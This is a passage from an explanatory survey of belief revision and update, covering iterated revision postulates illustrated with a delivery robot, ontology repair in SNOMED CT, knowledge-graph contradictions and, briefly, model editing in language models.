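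Renata Wassermann, who studied revision by agents with limited resources in the late 1990s, proposed limiting the change to the relevant part of the list. A program can start with the sentences that share a letter with the message, then add those that share a letter with these, and so on. Starting from ¬d, the robot reaches b→d and then b, but never c. In a list of 10,000 sentences, the program might have to examine only a few dozen.

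If the search runs until it reaches no new sentences, the robot finds every conflict with the message, because a consistent set of sentences about unrelated letters cannot contribute to one. But when most topics are linked, the search can spread through the whole list, and a robot that stops early may miss a conflict that depends on a long chain of rules. The robot also leaves in place any contradiction among sentences the search doesn't reach, such as two sentences about the canteen. It can still reason sensibly about deliveries if it draws conclusions only from the relevant part of the list.

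## What happens when information keeps arriving and the world keeps changing?

When the robot learns that it cannot deliver today (¬d), its engineer's ranking leads it to conclude that its battery is flat. Suppose a technician then measures the battery and finds it charged. To revise again, the robot needs a ranking that starts from its new beliefs, and the AGM postulates don't provide one. They determine only which worlds come first after ¬d: the two in which the battery is flat, the parcel is in room 3 and the robot cannot deliver. The other fourteen can follow in any order.

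That order determines what the robot concludes from the measurement. If the robot can deliver in the best remaining world with a charged battery, it will disregard what the dispatcher told it. If it cannot deliver in that world, it will conclude that its rule b→d is wrong.

### Four postulates for two messages

In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for an agent that learns p and then q. The postulates apply to an epistemic state S, which contains the agent's beliefs and the preferences that determine how those beliefs will change. Bel(S) is the set of beliefs in S, and S\*p\*q is the state after the agent learns p and then q.

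| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then Bel(S\*p\*q) = Bel(S\*q) | A more specific second message makes the first redundant. |
| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then Bel(S\*p\*q) = Bel(S\*q) | A second message that contradicts the first cancels it. |
| DP3 | If p ∈ Bel(S\*q), then p ∈ Bel(S\*p\*q) | If q alone would lead the agent to believe p, it still believes p after hearing p first. |
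| DP4 | If ¬p ∉ Bel(S\*q), then ¬p ∉ Bel(S\*p\*q) | If q alone would not lead the agent to reject p, hearing p first doesn't change that. |

The robot can illustrate all four:

- **DP1:** The dispatcher sends ¬d, then ¬d∧e ("you can't deliver, although the lift works"). The robot ends up with the beliefs it would have formed from the second message alone.
- **DP2:** The dispatcher sends ¬d, then corrects it to d. The robot returns to its original beliefs, including the belief that its battery is charged.
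- **DP3:** From ¬d alone, the robot would conclude that its battery is flat. If it first hears that the battery is flat and then hears ¬d, it must still believe that.
- **DP4:** The message ¬d gives the robot no reason to think the lift is broken. If it hears that the lift works and then hears ¬d, it must not conclude that the lift is broken.

In *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, Booth and Meyer (2011) explain how each postulate constrains the ranking when p is learned. DP1 preserves the order among worlds where p is true, and DP2 preserves the order among worlds where p is false. DP3 and DP4 prevent a world where p is true from falling relative to one where p is false. Learning p can therefore change the ranking only by moving worlds where p is true up relative to worlds where p is false.

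Full meet revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates, but Aravanis proves that it violates this set of four. For example, in the dispatcher's false alarm, the message ¬d removes the robot's other beliefs, and the correction brings back only d. DP2 requires the robot to regain the parcel's location too.

However, DP2 can itself make the robot lose a belief. Suppose the robot has no opinion about the building's two lifts, and a technician reports that both work (e∧f). The technician then says that the first one doesn't. Since ¬e contradicts e∧f, DP2 requires the robot to believe what it would have believed if it had heard only ¬e, so it no longer has an opinion about the second lift. If the technician had sent e and f as separate messages, the robot could have kept f.

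### Why a belief set is not enough

The postulates refer to epistemic states because no operation on belief sets can satisfy both DP2 and the AGM postulates. Abe and Bob, who disagreed about Ms. Smith's vote, show why. Suppose Abe at first believes only that she will vote for the subsidy (q), and Bob believes only that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it (p↔q). Both then learn that the party supports it (p), so they now have the same belief set, Cn({p, q}).

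Next, both learn ¬p. DP2 requires each to believe what he would have believed if he had learned only ¬p, so Abe must believe q and Bob must believe ¬q. A function that receives only the belief set Cn({p, q}) and the message ¬p cannot return both answers. Dalal's operator computes its ranking from the current beliefs, so under it both men believe q.

Darwiche and Pearl therefore weakened Extensionality. Their version requires two agents to form the same beliefs after equivalent messages only if the agents start with the same epistemic state, not just the same beliefs. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) notes that Darwiche and Pearl left open what an epistemic state is and required only that it determine a belief set. Booth and Meyer found the weakened condition too weak because it lets an agent form different rankings after p and after ¬¬p. They require equivalent messages to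 produce the same ranking as well.

### Three ways to reorder the worlds

Many operations satisfy the four postulates. Three of them treat a message p as follows:

- **Natural revision**, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the best worlds where p is true to the front and leaves the rest in their old order.
- **Lexicographic revision**, introduced by Abhaya Nayak, moves every world where p is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group.
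- **Restrained revision**, proposed by Booth and Meyer, moves the best worlds where p is true to the front, and otherwise uses p only to break ties.

Suppose the robot starts with its engineer's ranking and receives three messages. The dispatcher reports that the robot cannot deliver (¬d), a technician reports that the lift works (e), and the technician then measures the battery and reports that it is charged (b). After the first two messages, the robot believes that its battery is flat under all three methods. After the third, it believes it is in the best world with a charged battery, but which world that is depends on the method.

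Under natural revision, the first two messages rearrange only the worlds with a flat battery. The worlds with a charged battery stay where the engineer put them, so the robot goes back to the two worlds it started with. Restrained revision does the same, except that message e has broken the tie between those two worlds in favour of the one where the lift works. Under lexicographic revision, ¬d has moved every world where the robot cannot deliver ahead of every world where it can.

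| Method | Can the robot deliver? | Does the lift work? | What it has given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Yes | No opinion | The messages ¬d and e |
| Restrained | Yes | Yes | The message ¬d |
| Lexicographic | No | Yes | The rule b→d |

Natural revision does worst here. The robot loses the report about the lift because of an unrelated measurement. Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with a similar case. We see an animal that looks like a bird, then see that it is red, and then an expert tells us that it isn't a bird. Natural revision makes us stop believing that it is red. Booth and Meyer rule this out by replacing DP3 and DP4 with a stronger postulate, which requires the agent to believe p after learning p and then q if q alone would not lead it to reject p.

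Choosing between lexicographic and restrained revision is harder. Lexicographic revision keeps an earlier message whenever it is logically compatible with the next one. Booth and Meyer think this can give recent information too much weight. In their example, we see from far away that an animal is red, and a local tells us that if it is red, it is a bird. The animal then comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Lexicographic revision keeps the local's rule, so we conclude that the animal is not red, while restrained revision keeps our earlier observation that it is red.

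By contrast, an example from Darwiche and Pearl favors lexicographic revision over restrained revision. In it, we believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then get persuasive evidence against John, and then persuasive evidence against Mary. Lexicographic revision leads us to conclude that both were involved, which Darwiche and Pearl considered the right answer, whereas restrained revision clears John.

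The examples differ in which source deserves more trust, and we can't tell that from the order of arrival. If the dispatcher often makes mistakes, the robot should probably keep its rule and conclude that it can deliver. If the dispatcher has just seen that the street is closed, the robot should give up the rule. Booth and Meyer themselves propose choosing the operation to suit the context.

Another test of a revision method is whether it eventually leads to the truth. Aravanis cites work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, who showed that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can reach the truth in every problem that some learning method can solve. Natural revision, which changes the ranking least, cannot do this in general.

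### Storing the ranking

All three methods require a ranking of worlds, and there are far more rankings than belief sets. Two basic sentences give four worlds, which an agent can rank in 75 ways if it allows ties: 1 way with a single rank, 14 with two ranks, 36 with three and 24 with four. Three basic sentences give eight worlds and 545,835 rankings. The delivery robot's sixteen worlds have over five quadrillion rankings but only 65,536 belief sets.

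A program needs to store only one ranking at a time, and 20 bits are enough to identify one of 545,835 rankings. But n basic sentences allow at least 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 rankings, so no notation can describe them all briefly. With 300 basic sentences, most rankings take about 2³⁰⁰ bits or more, and a good notation can shorten only the more regular ones.

In *Representing states in iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2023) compares four notations. The most direct lists every pair of worlds in which the first is at least as plausible as the second. For the engineer's ranking, this list has 172 pairs.

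The second is a list of formulas, one for each rank. The engineer's ranking needs only four: b∧c∧d, ¬b∧c, b∧c∧¬d and ¬c.

The other two notations store a history of messages instead of the ranking, which the program reconstructs when needed. If all worlds start out equal, natural revision by the same four formulas, from last to first, produces the engineer's ranking. Liberatore proves that ranked lists and histories of natural revisions can always be converted into each other without exponential growth, because each natural revision adds at most one rank.

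A history of lexicographic revisions can be much shorter than the equivalent ranked list. Suppose the robot starts with no preferences and learns b, then b→d, then c. These messages produce six ranks, of which the first three match the engineer's and the other three repeat the pattern among the worlds where the parcel has moved. In general, n messages that each contain a different basic sentence put every world in a rank of its own, because the last message splits the worlds into two groups and each earlier message splits every group again. For 300 such messages, a ranked list would need at least 2³⁰⁰ − 1 formulas. Conversely, Liberatore shows that any ranked list can be turned into a lexicographic history with only a modest increase in size.

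The program can compute its beliefs after a new message by applying Nebel's linear revision to the history, with one message per rank and the newest at the top.

The history grows with every message, though, and *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) points out that some histories are very long. The program can safely delete some messages. If the dispatcher sends ¬d in the morning and d in the afternoon, the program can delete the morning's message from a lexicographic history, because the afternoon's message already separates the worlds where the robot can deliver from those where it can't.

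### Training a neural network as a series of revisions

Aravanis applies these ideas to neural networks with binary inputs and a single yes-or-no output. Each combination of inputs is a world, and the worlds for which the network outputs yes determine its belief set at any moment. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, so it produces a series of belief sets.

Aravanis had already shown that full meet revision followed by full meet contraction can reproduce any single training step. The newer theorem uses lexicographic revision and a similar form of contraction, which both satisfy the postulates for repeated change. One fixed pair of these operations can reproduce the whole series, with one revision and one contraction per step, if for any three stages in order, the first differs from the third wherever the second does. A network that answers an input correctly, then wrongly,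 then correctly again breaks this condition, and ordinary training does not prevent this.

In one experiment, a network learned to answer yes when at least two of its three inputs were 1. It began by answering yes to everything, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 62.5%, 75% and finally 100%. The condition held throughout, but each step only ruled out more worlds, so plain expansion would describe this training just as well. In a second experiment, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its accuracy on 30 training images rose from 43% to 97%. Each image had 100 black or white pixels, so the condition applies to 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, but the reported results cover only 30 of them.

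The theorem translates training into the language of belief change. It constructs the sentences for each step from the network's answers before and after that step, so it doesn't predict what a network will learn from its data. It covers only the network's answers, not the weights that produce them.

### When the world has changed

So far, every message has corrected a mistake or filled a gap in the robot's beliefs about a fixed situation. But situations change as batteries run down and people move parcels. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that such changes need a different operation, which they called update. Their examples include raising an employee's salary in a database and recording the effects of a robot's actions.

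The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If an agent learns that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If it learns instead that somebody has since put a book there, it should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

The agent starts with two worlds. Revision keeps those that fit the message. Update asks, for each world, what it would have turned into.

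| World at the start | Revision: there is a book | Update: somebody has put a book there |
|---|---|---|
| Book, no magazine | Stays | Stays as it is |
| Magazine, no book | Drops out | Becomes a world with both |
| What the agent believes | A book and no magazine | A book, and perhaps a magazine |

In general, each world w has its own ranking of all worlds by how close they are to w, with w itself first. Writing K◇p for the update of K by p:

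worlds of K◇p = all the worlds where p is true that are nearest to some world of K

Revision uses a single ranking for the whole belief set and may discard some of the worlds the agent considers possible, whereas update carries every one forward. Update therefore violates the AGM postulate of Vacuity. The message about the book was compatible with the agent's beliefs, but simply adding it would have given the wrong answer. Update also cannot repair a contradiction, because an inconsistent belief set has no worlds to carry forward.

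The best-known update operation is Winslett's possible models approach. *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) gives it as an example of an operation that satisfies Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. Like Satoh's revision operator, it uses set inclusion to compare the sets of basic sentences that change, but it does so separately for each world the agent considers possible.

Updating to the nearest worlds sometimes goes wrong when the message contains "or". Suppose the table is empty and the agent is told that somebody has put a book or a magazine on it, or both. In the nearest worlds, only one of them is on the table, so the agent concludes that they aren't both there. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, argue that an update operation should not treat "or" as exclusive. They examined ten update operations and found that most violate most of Katsuno and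 Mendelzon's postulates. They think all but one of the violated postulates are at fault, so there is less agreement about which postulates update should satisfy than about which ones revision should.

### Using the wrong operation

The same sentence can require either operation. Suppose a parcel is in locker 1 or locker 2, but not both, and the robot's system receives ¬q₁, "locker 1 is empty".

If the robot has just opened locker 1 and found it empty, the system should revise its beliefs and conclude that the parcel is in locker 2. If the system updates instead, it turns the possible world with the parcel in locker 1 into one where both lockers are empty. The robot then no longer knows where the parcel is, although it had enough information to work it out.

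If the message means that a colleague has cleared out locker 1, the system should update. The parcel may be in locker 2, or the colleague may have taken it from locker 1. A system that revises instead will be certain that the parcel is in locker 2, and may tell the customer so.

A system can't always determine which operation it needs. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner who believes that the bird Tweety has a broken wing, then gets evidence that it doesn't. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken, and the evidence alone doesn't show which. Whoever designs the robot's messages should therefore include when a fact held or what event took place.

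### Attaching times to sentences

Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested storing each sentence with the time at which it holds. Suppose exactly one of the book and the magazine was on the table at t₁, and somebody had put a book there by t₂. Learning that the book was already there at t₁ adds "book at t₁", which rules out a magazine at t₁. Learning that somebody put a book there later adds "book at t₂", which leaves open whether the book or the magazine was there at t₁.

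If each proposition includes a time, the system doesn't need a separate update operation. "The battery is charged at 9:00" stays true when the battery runs down at noon, so the two readings don't conflict and the robot has no reason to doubt its sensor. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* notes that revision requires only the propositions describing the world to be static, not the world itself. Some memory systems for language models store time intervals with their facts for the same reason.

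Times also let the system work out what was true earlier. Suppose a colleague has cleared out locker 1, and the robot then finds locker 2 empty. The robot can conclude that the parcel was in locker 1 at t₁ and ask the colleague for it. Without times, it would know only that both lockers are empty now.

That inference also assumes that nobody touched locker 2 in the meantime. Without rules about what stays the same, the system can't conclude anything about t₂ from what it knows about t₁. The frame problem is the problem of writing these rules concisely. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) illustrates it with ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 combinations of on and off. Flipping one switch changes only one bulb, so the rules shouldn't have to describe the effect separately for every combination.

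Many early solutions assumed that as little as possible changes, but this didn't always single out the expected outcome. In a famous example, somebody loads a gun, waits and then shoots at a person. We expect the person to die. But a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person survives has just as few unexplained changes, so the assumption doesn't rule it out.

Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution has the engineer write one rule for each changeable fact, stating exactly when it is true after an action. For the book, the rule could be:

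book at the next step ↔ somebody puts a book there ∨ (book now ∧ nobody takes it away)

Under a similar rule, the gun stays loaded unless somebody unloads or fires it, so it can't unload itself during the wait. The number of rules grows with the number of facts, not with the number of facts multiplied by the number of actions. But the engineer has to know everything that can change each fact. If a draught can blow the magazine off the table and the rule leaves this out, the system will keep believing the magazine is there.

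### Events and observations in one stream

The postulates for repeated revision don't carry over directly to repeated update, a problem that *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) takes up. Suppose a table has only a magazine on it. Somebody clears the table, and then somebody puts a book on it. "There is a book" contradicts "the table is empty", so the postulate DP2 would require the agent to believe what it would have believed from the second event alone, that the table has both a book and a magazine. But the magazine is gone, because adding the book doesn't undo the clearing of the table, whereas in revision a later message can cancel an earlier report.

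A working robot receives both kinds of message, often in alternation. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) studies operators for such mixed sequences. When nothing happens between observations, these operators always satisfy the four Darwiche-Pearl postulates, even if they are built from a one-step revision operation that violates the postulates when repeated.

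## How are ontologies repaired when they imply something false?

An ontology describes the concepts of a field, such as anatomy, and how they relate to one another. Engineers usually write large ontologies in description logics, which are restricted languages for describing concepts and the individuals that belong to them. Many errors become apparent only when a program draws a conclusion that a specialist knows is false. The engineer then has a contraction problem, which is to remove the false conclusion while losing as little else as possible.

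### What a description logic can express

*Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) takes its examples from EL, a small description logic. EL has a concept ⊤ that covers everything, and two ways to build new concepts. The symbol ⊓ means "and", so Parent ⊓ Rich covers rich parents. ∃ describes things by what they are related to, so ∃hasChild.Rich covers everyone who has a rich child.

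An EL ontology contains general axioms, which relate concepts, and assertions, which are facts about individuals. For example:

- General axiom: ∃hasChild.⊤ ⊑ Parent (anyone who has a child is a parent)
- Assertion: hasChild(anna, carl) (Carl is Anna's child)

Together these entail Parent(anna).

EL has neither "not" nor "or", and a program can decide in polynomial time whether a sentence follows from an EL ontology. These limits also mean that an EL ontology can never contradict itself, however wrong it is. Every EL sentence is true in an interpretation with a single object that falls under every concept and bears every relation to itself. A consistency check therefore finds no errors, so somebody has to notice that a conclusion is false.

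### Contraction without "if"

The AGM model assumes a logic with all the usual connectives. Wassermann points out that many description logics can't express the negation of a general axiom. EL, for example, can't express "some parents are not rich", the negation of "all parents are rich". The Levi identity removes the negation of a new axiom before adding the axiom, so it can't be used in these cases, though an agent can sometimes add first and remove afterwards, as with lists. Recovery causes a deeper problem, which affects contraction itself.

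Suppose an ontology contains only ∃hasChild.Rich(anna), "Anna has a rich child", and the engineer has to give up "Anna has a child". The first sentence implies the second, so the engineer must give up both, leaving only logical truths. If the engineer later adds back "Anna has a child", nothing implies that the child is rich, so Recovery fails. In classical logic, the engineer could have kept "if Anna has a child, she has a rich child". EL cannot express this about Anna alone, and the general axiom "anyone who has a child has a rich child" is too strong because the original ontology did not imply it.

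Giorgos Flouris showed that a logic has contractions that satisfy all six basic AGM postulates exactly when it is decomposable. In a decomposable logic, if a belief set K contains a smaller belief set B that includes more than logical truths, then K also contains another smaller belief set C such that B and C together imply all of K. EL and many other description logics are not decomposable. For example, if K follows from "Anna has a rich child" and B follows from "Anna has a child", C would have to add that the child is rich without implying all of K, and no EL sentence does that.

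Flouris, Plexousakis and Antoniou showed that only Recovery causes the problem, since the other five postulates can be satisfied together in any logic that meets the three basic conditions on Cn. But those five allow an agent to forget everything. Relevance, the postulate Hansson used for lists, can replace Recovery. It allows the engineer to drop "Anna has a rich child", because putting that sentence back would imply "Anna has a child" again, but not to drop an unrelated fact about Carl. According to Wassermann, the operations on belief sets that satisfy Relevance and the other five postulates are exactly the partial meet contractions, even in logics that are not decomposable. In classical logic, Relevance and Recovery are interchangeable here, so the new postulates extend the AGM model without changing it where it already worked.

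### How a finger amputation became a hand amputation

SNOMED CT is a medical terminology that covers most of health care and is based on EL. The 379,704 axioms in its January 2005 release implied that every finger amputation is also an amputation of the hand and of the upper limb. A search for patients who had lost a hand would have included patients who had lost only a finger.

The error came from a workaround. EL can't express that parthood is transitive, so a program can't conclude from "the finger is part of the hand" and "the hand is part of the upper limb" that the finger is part of the upper limb. The designers of SNOMED CT therefore used three concepts for a body part such as the hand: the entire hand, its proper parts, and a "hand structure" that covers both. They classified every finger structure as a proper part of the hand. Since "is a" is transitive in EL, a program can follow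 these links from the finger to the upper limb.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, explain the error with a simplified ontology of 12 axioms. Four of them imply the false conclusion (≡ means that each side implies the other):

1. AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure
2. AmputationOfHand ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure
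3. FingerStructure ⊑ HandPart
4. HandPart ⊑ HandStructure ⊓ ∃part.EntireHand

By axiom 1, the site of a finger amputation is a finger structure. By axioms 3 and 4, a finger structure is a hand part and therefore a hand structure. Axiom 2 then wrongly classifies the operation as a hand amputation. The same reasoning also classifies an injury to a finger as an injury to the hand, which is correct.

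### Finding six axioms among 379,704

These four axioms are a kernel for the false conclusion. Ontology researchers call the search for kernels "axiom pinpointing". Baader and Suntisrivaraporn tried three methods on the real SNOMED CT.

The simplest, which tests one axiom at a time like the solver-based search through the robot's list, had not finished after 24 hours.

The second method splits the ontology in half. If one half implies the conclusion, the program discards the other and splits the remaining half again. If neither does, the program searches each half while keeping the axioms needed from the other. This method finds a kernel of nine axioms in only about a hundred tests. For the finger amputation, it found a kernel of six axioms in 26 minutes.

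The third method first discards axioms that cannot contribute to the conclusion. It starts with the name "amputation of finger" and collects every axiom whose left side uses only names it has already reached. The names on the right side of each collected axiom then count as reached too. In the simplified ontology, this discards the two definitions of injuries, because the method never reaches the concept of an injury. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn proved that the collected axioms include every kernel for every conclusion of the form "amputation of finger is a ...". In the real ontology, the program collected 57 axioms in 0.04 seconds and then found the kernel in half a second.

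The program also checked for a second kernel. Any other kernel would lack at least one of the six axioms, so the false conclusion would still follow without that axiom. The conclusion no longer followed when any one of the six was removed, so they were the only kernel.

In a sample of 27,477 other conclusions, 78% of the kernels found had ten axioms or fewer and the largest had 36, so an engineer can read most of them in full. About two thirds of the conclusions had only one kernel. Finding a kernel is easy in this logic, but deciding whether one exists with at most k axioms is NP-complete.

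### Correcting the model

A kernel shows which axioms together produce an error, but not which of them is wrong. Deleting any one of the four axioms would remove the false conclusion. However, without axiom 3 or 4, the simplified ontology would no longer imply that the finger is part of the hand, or that an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand. Deleting axiom 1 or 2 would remove the definition of an operation.

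Baader and Suntisrivaraporn point out that the error would not have occurred if axioms 1 and 2 had referred to the entire finger and the entire hand. An engineer who corrects them this way adds to the ontology as well as contracting it, because the corrected axiom 2 implies that the site of every hand amputation is an entire hand, which the old axioms did not. To make this correction, the engineer has to know something about amputations that the ontology did not contain.

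Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues, in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, proposed removing the workaround altogether. They used EL+, an extension of EL that can express transitivity and other rules about relations and is still fast. Their model has two relations for locations:

- An injury *has a location*. Whatever has its location in a part also has its location in the whole, so an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand.
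- An amputation *has an exact location*, which does not carry over from the part to the whole.

When they tested the proposal on the anatomical part of SNOMED CT, it reduced the number of anatomical concepts from 54,380 to 18,125 and the time to compute the hierarchy from 900 seconds to 19.

In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues later found that the new model has to define the auxiliary concepts, such as "hand structure", and preserve the conclusions that followed from them, because other parts of the terminology use these concepts. This requires a further rule that any part of a proper part is itself a proper part. Together with the other rules, it creates a circular dependency that OWL 2, a standard language for ontologies on the web, forbids, but that the more permissive logic EL++ allows.

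### Why deleting whole axioms loses too much

When a conclusion has several kernels, the usual repair method computes all of them and deletes a hitting set. *Optimal Repairs in Ontology Engineering as Pseudo-Contractions in Belief Change* (Baader, 2023) shows how closely this matches the theory of belief bases. If the engineer deletes no more than necessary, the result is a remainder. Ontology engineers had been carrying out kernel contraction under another name and had had little contact with belief change researchers.

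One difference is that ontology engineers usually consider each repair separately. Suppose an ontology contains the facts that Jerry is rich and that Jerry is famous, and the general axioms that anyone rich and famous is arrogant and has a bodyguard. An engineer might delete "Jerry is famous" to remove the conclusion "Jerry is arrogant", but delete "Jerry is rich" to remove "Jerry has a bodyguard". Each repair is as small as possible, but together they violate Uniformity, because exactly the same facts imply both conclusions.

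A more serious problem is that the result depends on how somebody divided the information, as it did when the robot's engineer typed b∧c on one line. Suppose an ontology contains the single assertion (Parent ⊓ Rich)(anna), "Anna is a parent and rich", and the engineer has to give up "Anna is rich". The only kernel is the assertion itself, so deleting it leaves nothing. If somebody had entered the two facts separately, "Anna is a parent" would have survived.

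The postulate of Inclusion causes this loss, because it allows the new list to contain only sentences from the old one. A pseudo-contraction, an idea that goes back to Hansson's work in 1989, has to satisfy only a weaker condition:

Cn(A÷p) ⊆ Cn(A)

The engineer may now write new sentences, provided that they follow from the old list. One way to construct a pseudo-contraction is to add some consequences to the list first and then contract it as usual. For Anna, the engineer splits the conjunction, which gives three assertions:

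(Parent ⊓ Rich)(anna), Parent(anna), Rich(anna)

The first and third each imply "Anna is rich" on their own, so each is a kernel and both must be removed, leaving "Anna is a parent".

The engineer still has to decide which consequences to add. Splitting conjunctions adds only claims that somebody entered. At the other extreme, adding every consequence turns the list back into a belief set, which may be infinite.

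### When is there a best repair?

Ontology researchers have tried to find an optimal repair for an ontology that implies something false. A repair is a finite ontology that follows from the old one and does not imply the unwanted conclusion. It is optimal if no other repair implies everything it does and more.

In an example from Baader, Tom believes that Ben has a parent, Jerry, who is rich and famous, and that the children of rich and famous people are arrogant. He then meets Ben, who isn't arrogant. Tom refuses to give up his general belief, so he has to change one of three facts: that Jerry is Ben's parent, that Jerry is rich, or that Jerry is famous. If he deletes "Jerry is famous", he also loses the consequence that Ben has a famous parent. An optimal repair deletes "Jerry is famous" but adds that Ben has a famous parent, who must be somebody other than Jerry.

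This keeps more consequences, but it is a strange thing for Tom to believe. His only reason for thinking that Ben had a famous parent was that Jerry was famous. If a derived belief should go when its support goes, it was better to delete the fact and add nothing. The case of Anna is different, because somebody had entered the claim that she is a parent. Optimal repairs treat all consequences as worth keeping, as the AGM model does, so they share its weakness of keeping beliefs that have lost their reasons.

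Sometimes there is no optimal repair. Suppose the general axioms state that every dog has a dog as a parent, and that anything with a dog as a parent is a dog. The only fact is that Rex is a dog, and the engineer has to give it up. A repair can keep "Rex has a parent", "Rex has a grandparent", and so on, but a finite list of such facts must stop at some generation, so the engineer can always improve it by adding one more. Stating that one of Rex's ancestors is a dog would avoid this limit, but it would also imply that Rex is a dog. Guimarães and colleagues showed that endless chains also make the richer logic ALC incompatible with eviction.

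Baader gives conditions that rule out such cases when the engineer changes only facts, not general axioms. The relations between named individuals must not form a loop, and the general axioms must not lead from any concept through a chain of relations back to the same concept, as they do for dogs. If both conditions hold, every repair follows from an optimal one.

Another solution is to let the facts mention unnamed individuals, which ensures that optimal repairs always exist. The engineer can write that Rex has an unnamed parent that is also its own parent. This is biologically impossible, but it implies every sentence in the series without implying that Rex is a dog. The repair is acceptable only because the method compares ontologies by what they imply about named individuals.

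None of this would have corrected SNOMED CT, because the error was in the general axioms. In such cases, an engineer can weaken an axiom instead of deleting it. Axiom 2 combines two claims: that the site of every hand amputation is a hand structure, and that every amputation whose site is a hand structure is a hand amputation. The engineer can keep the first claim and restrict the second to amputations of the entire hand. This removes the false conclusion without adding anything that the old ontology didn't already imply.

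### Turning repairs into contractions

Baader and Wassermann (2024), in *Contractions Based on Optimal Repairs*, use optimal repairs instead of remainders. As in partial meet contraction, the engineer can select one repair or several. If they select several, the result is the strongest ontology of the permitted kind that follows from each of them.

Tom's case shows why this differs from intersecting lists. Suppose he can't decide whether Jerry is not rich or not famous. Deleting one fact or the other gives two lists, and the only sentence they share is that Jerry is Ben's parent. But the two corresponding optimal repairs both imply that Jerry is Ben's parent, that Ben has a rich parent, and that Ben has a famous parent, so Tom keeps all three beliefs.

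Baader and Wassermann prove a representation theorem for these operations. If each request has finitely many optimal repairs and every repair follows from one of them, the operations are exactly those that satisfy six postulates, which include Relevance and versions of Success and Vacuity, but not Recovery. The repaired ontology doesn't depend on how the engineer divided the original into sentences, and it can stay finite. Contraction of belief sets is a special case. The theorem doesn't apply to Rex, however, because it requires the optimal repairs to exist.

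The method also makes selecting a single repair more reasonable. Maxichoice contraction gave the robot an unfounded belief about the lift, but Baader and Wassermann note that this problem arises only in logics that contain full propositional logic, which EL does not. An engineer who knows the field can find the right repair by answering questions about whether particular statements are true, and the number of questions grows only polynomially. The engineer's answers supply the preferences that the AGM postulates leave open.

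When no expert is available, a program needs a rule for choosing among repairs. Jabbour, Ma and Raddaoui (2024), in *Towards a Principle-based Framework for Repair Selection in Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, propose principles for evaluating such rules. They distinguish rules that use information about individual formulas to compare repairs from rules that don't. Almeida and Casals list Baader and Wassermann's paper among the work that has formally connected AGM theory with ontology repair. They also include Souza's 2024 master's thesis at the University of São Paulo, which aims to bring belief change methods closer to optimal repairs.

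### Contradictions in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores many facts as links between individuals, such as "Pedro, born in, Massaguassú", often together with an ontology. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict way to prevent contradictions in such a graph. The system accepts an update only if the facts remain consistent with the ontology, and it records the source and time of every item.

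If the system only runs this check, the result depends on the order in which facts arrive. For example, if the ontology allows each person only one birthplace and the wrong one arrives first, the system will reject the right one. The check also depends on what the ontology can express. With an EL ontology, the system would accept every update, because EL cannot express the rule that nobody has two birthplaces. Tzitzikas and colleagues warn that consistency does not establish that a fact is correct, and they also require applicable evidence.

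Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, is more tolerant of conflicting statements. Editors can enter two different birthplaces for the same person, each with its own references. They can mark a statement as preferred, or as deprecated if it is known to be wrong. Software flags violations of rules such as "one birthplace per person" but generally doesn't block them. A simple query returns only the best-ranked statements, while a more detailed one can retrieve the rest.

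Attributing statements to their sources works because "according to the parish register, Pedro was born in Massaguassú" is compatible with a different claim from another source, just as two battery readings with different times are. The graph can hold both without implying every statement, and the editors can postpone choosing between them. But a program that needs a single birthplace still has to choose, and if nobody has ranked the statements, the graph gives it both.

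## Do language models and their memories revise beliefs as a knowledge base does?

A language model is trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. If somebody asks an assistant built on such a model where Pedro was born, the answer may come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. It may come from the current conversation, if the user has already mentioned Massaguassú. It may also come from an external memory, a store of notes from which a program copies relevant entries into the conversation.

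A language model's external memory resembles a knowledge base, but its weights and the conversation do not. Nobody can read a list of sentences off the weights. Text is only ever added to a conversation, so a sentence the user takes back is still there when the model writes its next answer.

### Editing the weights

Researchers use model editing to try to change one fact in a trained model without retraining it. An engineer picks a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" and adjusts the weights until the model completes it with the new title. Researchers published at least 17 papers on model editing in 2023. Several research groups also wanted the model's other answers to stay consistent with the new one. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this goal makes model editing a case of belief revision, with all its unsolved difficulties.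 They listed twelve open problems.

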